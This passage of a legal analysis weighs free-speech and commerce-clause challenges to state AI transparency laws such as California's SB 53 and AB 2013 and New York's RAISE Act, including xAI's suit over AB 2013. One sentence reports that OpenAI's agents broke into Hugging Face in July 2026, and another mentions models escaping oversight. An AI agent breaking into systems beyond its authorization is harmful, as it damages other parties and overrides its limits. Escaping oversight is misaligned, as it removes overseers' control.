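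*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court found, 5 to 4, that the clinics were likely to win because the notice concerned the state's services rather than their own, and abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to state in their advertisements that they had no license. Although this was a fact about the centers themselves, the Court ruled against the state because the harm the state cited was hypothetical and the required notice could drown out a short advertisement. The Court said it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

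The Ninth Circuit moved further from *Zauderer* in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. The court held that these definitions were opinions on contested political questions and went beyond the terms of a commercial transaction. It applied strict scrutiny and reversed a judge's refusal to block that part of the law.

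### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024. The law has no compute threshold. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop their systems, covering twelve listed topics.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. (By then xAI also owned X, whose operator had won the 2024 case.) It made three claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes trade secrets without compensation in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that its requirements are unconstitutionally vague.

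On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block enforcement of California's AI training data law while the case continued. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. AI Law Wiki calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, although the judge did not decide whether the law was valid. The ruling does not end the case, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) points out.

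On appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California answered in July that the law serves an important interest in informing the public. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief supporting transparency laws, the Knight Institute argues that companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that disclosure lets users make informed decisions.

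A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and appeared skeptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The judges cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, which suggests that they see AB 2013 as closer to those laws than to the social media reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

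*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the complaint as a preview of arguments that companies could make against other laws. Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are facts about what went into a model, whereas the frontier framework required by SB 53 also calls for judgments about danger. California would therefore have great difficulty defending the framework requirement if xAI won its speech claim, and the requirement could still be struck down if xAI lost. The ruling would not bind the courts that would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois acts.

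The trade secret claim is much weaker against the frontier laws because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 let developers redact trade secrets, while AB 2013 contains no exception for them.

### The transparency report

The basic report is about as likely to survive a free speech challenge as any compelled speech. It consists of facts about the developer's own product, such as the release date and supported languages, much like the information on a label, and it takes an afternoon to write.

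Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which means the statute requires them to state opinions as well as facts. A model's score of 55 percent on a biology exam is a fact, but the conclusion that the model therefore poses an acceptable risk is an opinion. A developer could also rely on *NIFLA* to argue that the harm is hypothetical, since no model has caused a disaster on the statutory scale. That argument has been harder to make since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is difficult to reconcile with the developers' own published warnings about weapons and cyberattacks.

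### The published framework

*X Corp.* is the strongest precedent against the framework requirement. The social media law required companies to disclose how they defined extremism, and SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Whether AI poses such a risk is politically disputed. A company that thinks the fear is exaggerated must still publish a document organized around it, then follow that document or pay a penalty.

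California has a reasonable answer. The 2024 case concerned a company's opinions about its users' speech, amid suspicion that the state wanted companies to remove lawful posts. A frontier framework mainly describes how a developer tests and secures its own product. SB 53 does not require developers to call their models dangerous, and it lets them set their own thresholds. This freedom over content weakens SB 53 as regulation, but it helps the state here because a developer can publish a framework that largely describes procedures.

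If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether the law is narrowly tailored. The developer could argue that California already accepts confidential summaries of risk from internal use and could receive frameworks the same way. The state would have to show that publication itself reduces risk, for example by letting outside researchers find gaps and employees recognize broken promises.

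New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" makes its framework more useful to readers but slightly easier to challenge on free speech grounds, since a company has to reveal more of its own reasoning. Illinois also requires developers to publish an auditor's report, so a developer may have to publish an outsider's criticism of its conduct. Companies already publish their financial auditors' opinions, but those auditors apply far more settled standards.

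### Incident reports and other confidential filings

The free speech objection to incident reports is weak because the reports are short and mostly factual. Businesses routinely send governments similar reports about workplace injuries, chemical spills and drug side effects. However, explaining why an event qualifies can involve some judgment about whether it increased catastrophic risk.

Keeping a disclosure confidential does not by itself remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give opinions on potential harm and pushed them to restrict content. Confidential summaries of the risks from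 a developer's internal use of its models resemble those assessments more than incident reports do, but the summaries concern a model's escape from oversight or its use in an attack, not what people may read.

### The ban on false statements

A state may prohibit false or misleading commercial speech, so the ban does not violate the First Amendment when it covers a sales claim. For example, a developer would not be protected if it told hospitals that its model cannot give expert help with a pathogen when its own tests show that it can.

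SB 53's ban on false statements also applies outside sales. It could cover a chief executive who writes in a newspaper that fears of AI catastrophe are nonsense and that the company's models could never contribute to one. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. The California Supreme Court took a broad view of commercial speech in 2002, when it allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Under that approach, the executive's specific claim about the company's models could still count as commercial speech, but the general opinion about AI would not. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which further reduces the risk to protected speech. A court would therefore be more likely to protect a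 particular speaker than to strike down the whole ban.

### Which clauses are most exposed

The framework faces the most serious speech objection, and the objections based on interstate commerce are strongest against particular applications of the laws.

| Clause | Best objection | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Compelled opinion on a contested subject | Serious; depends on the level of scrutiny |
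| Risk assessments in the transparency report | The same | Moderate; weaker for test results |
| Basic transparency report | Compelled speech | Weak |
| Incident report | Compelled speech | Weak |
| Ban on false statements | Punishes opinions in public debate | Weak for claims about products, serious for political statements |
| SB 53's internal-use summaries | Control of conduct wholly outside the state | Serious for a company with no ties to California, otherwise moderate |
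| New York's scope clause | The same, where others bring in a model against its developer's wishes | Moderate |
| New York's levy | Unfair apportionment | Depends on the formula |
| New York's exemption for its own universities | Discrimination | Serious in principle, with little practical effect |
| The frontier laws as a whole | Burden clearly exceeds local benefit | Weak |

A successful challenge would probably remove only part of a law. SB 53 is severable, so if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the incident reports and the protections for safety staff would remain. The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, which the First Amendment protects much less than speech. But the Attorney General might still be unable to enforce that duty, because a company that no longer had to write a framework could withdraw the one it had. California could respond by writing its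 own safety standards. Those would compel less speech, but they would prescribe how a model must behave, and a developer could then make the argument about separate training runs that fails against SB 53.
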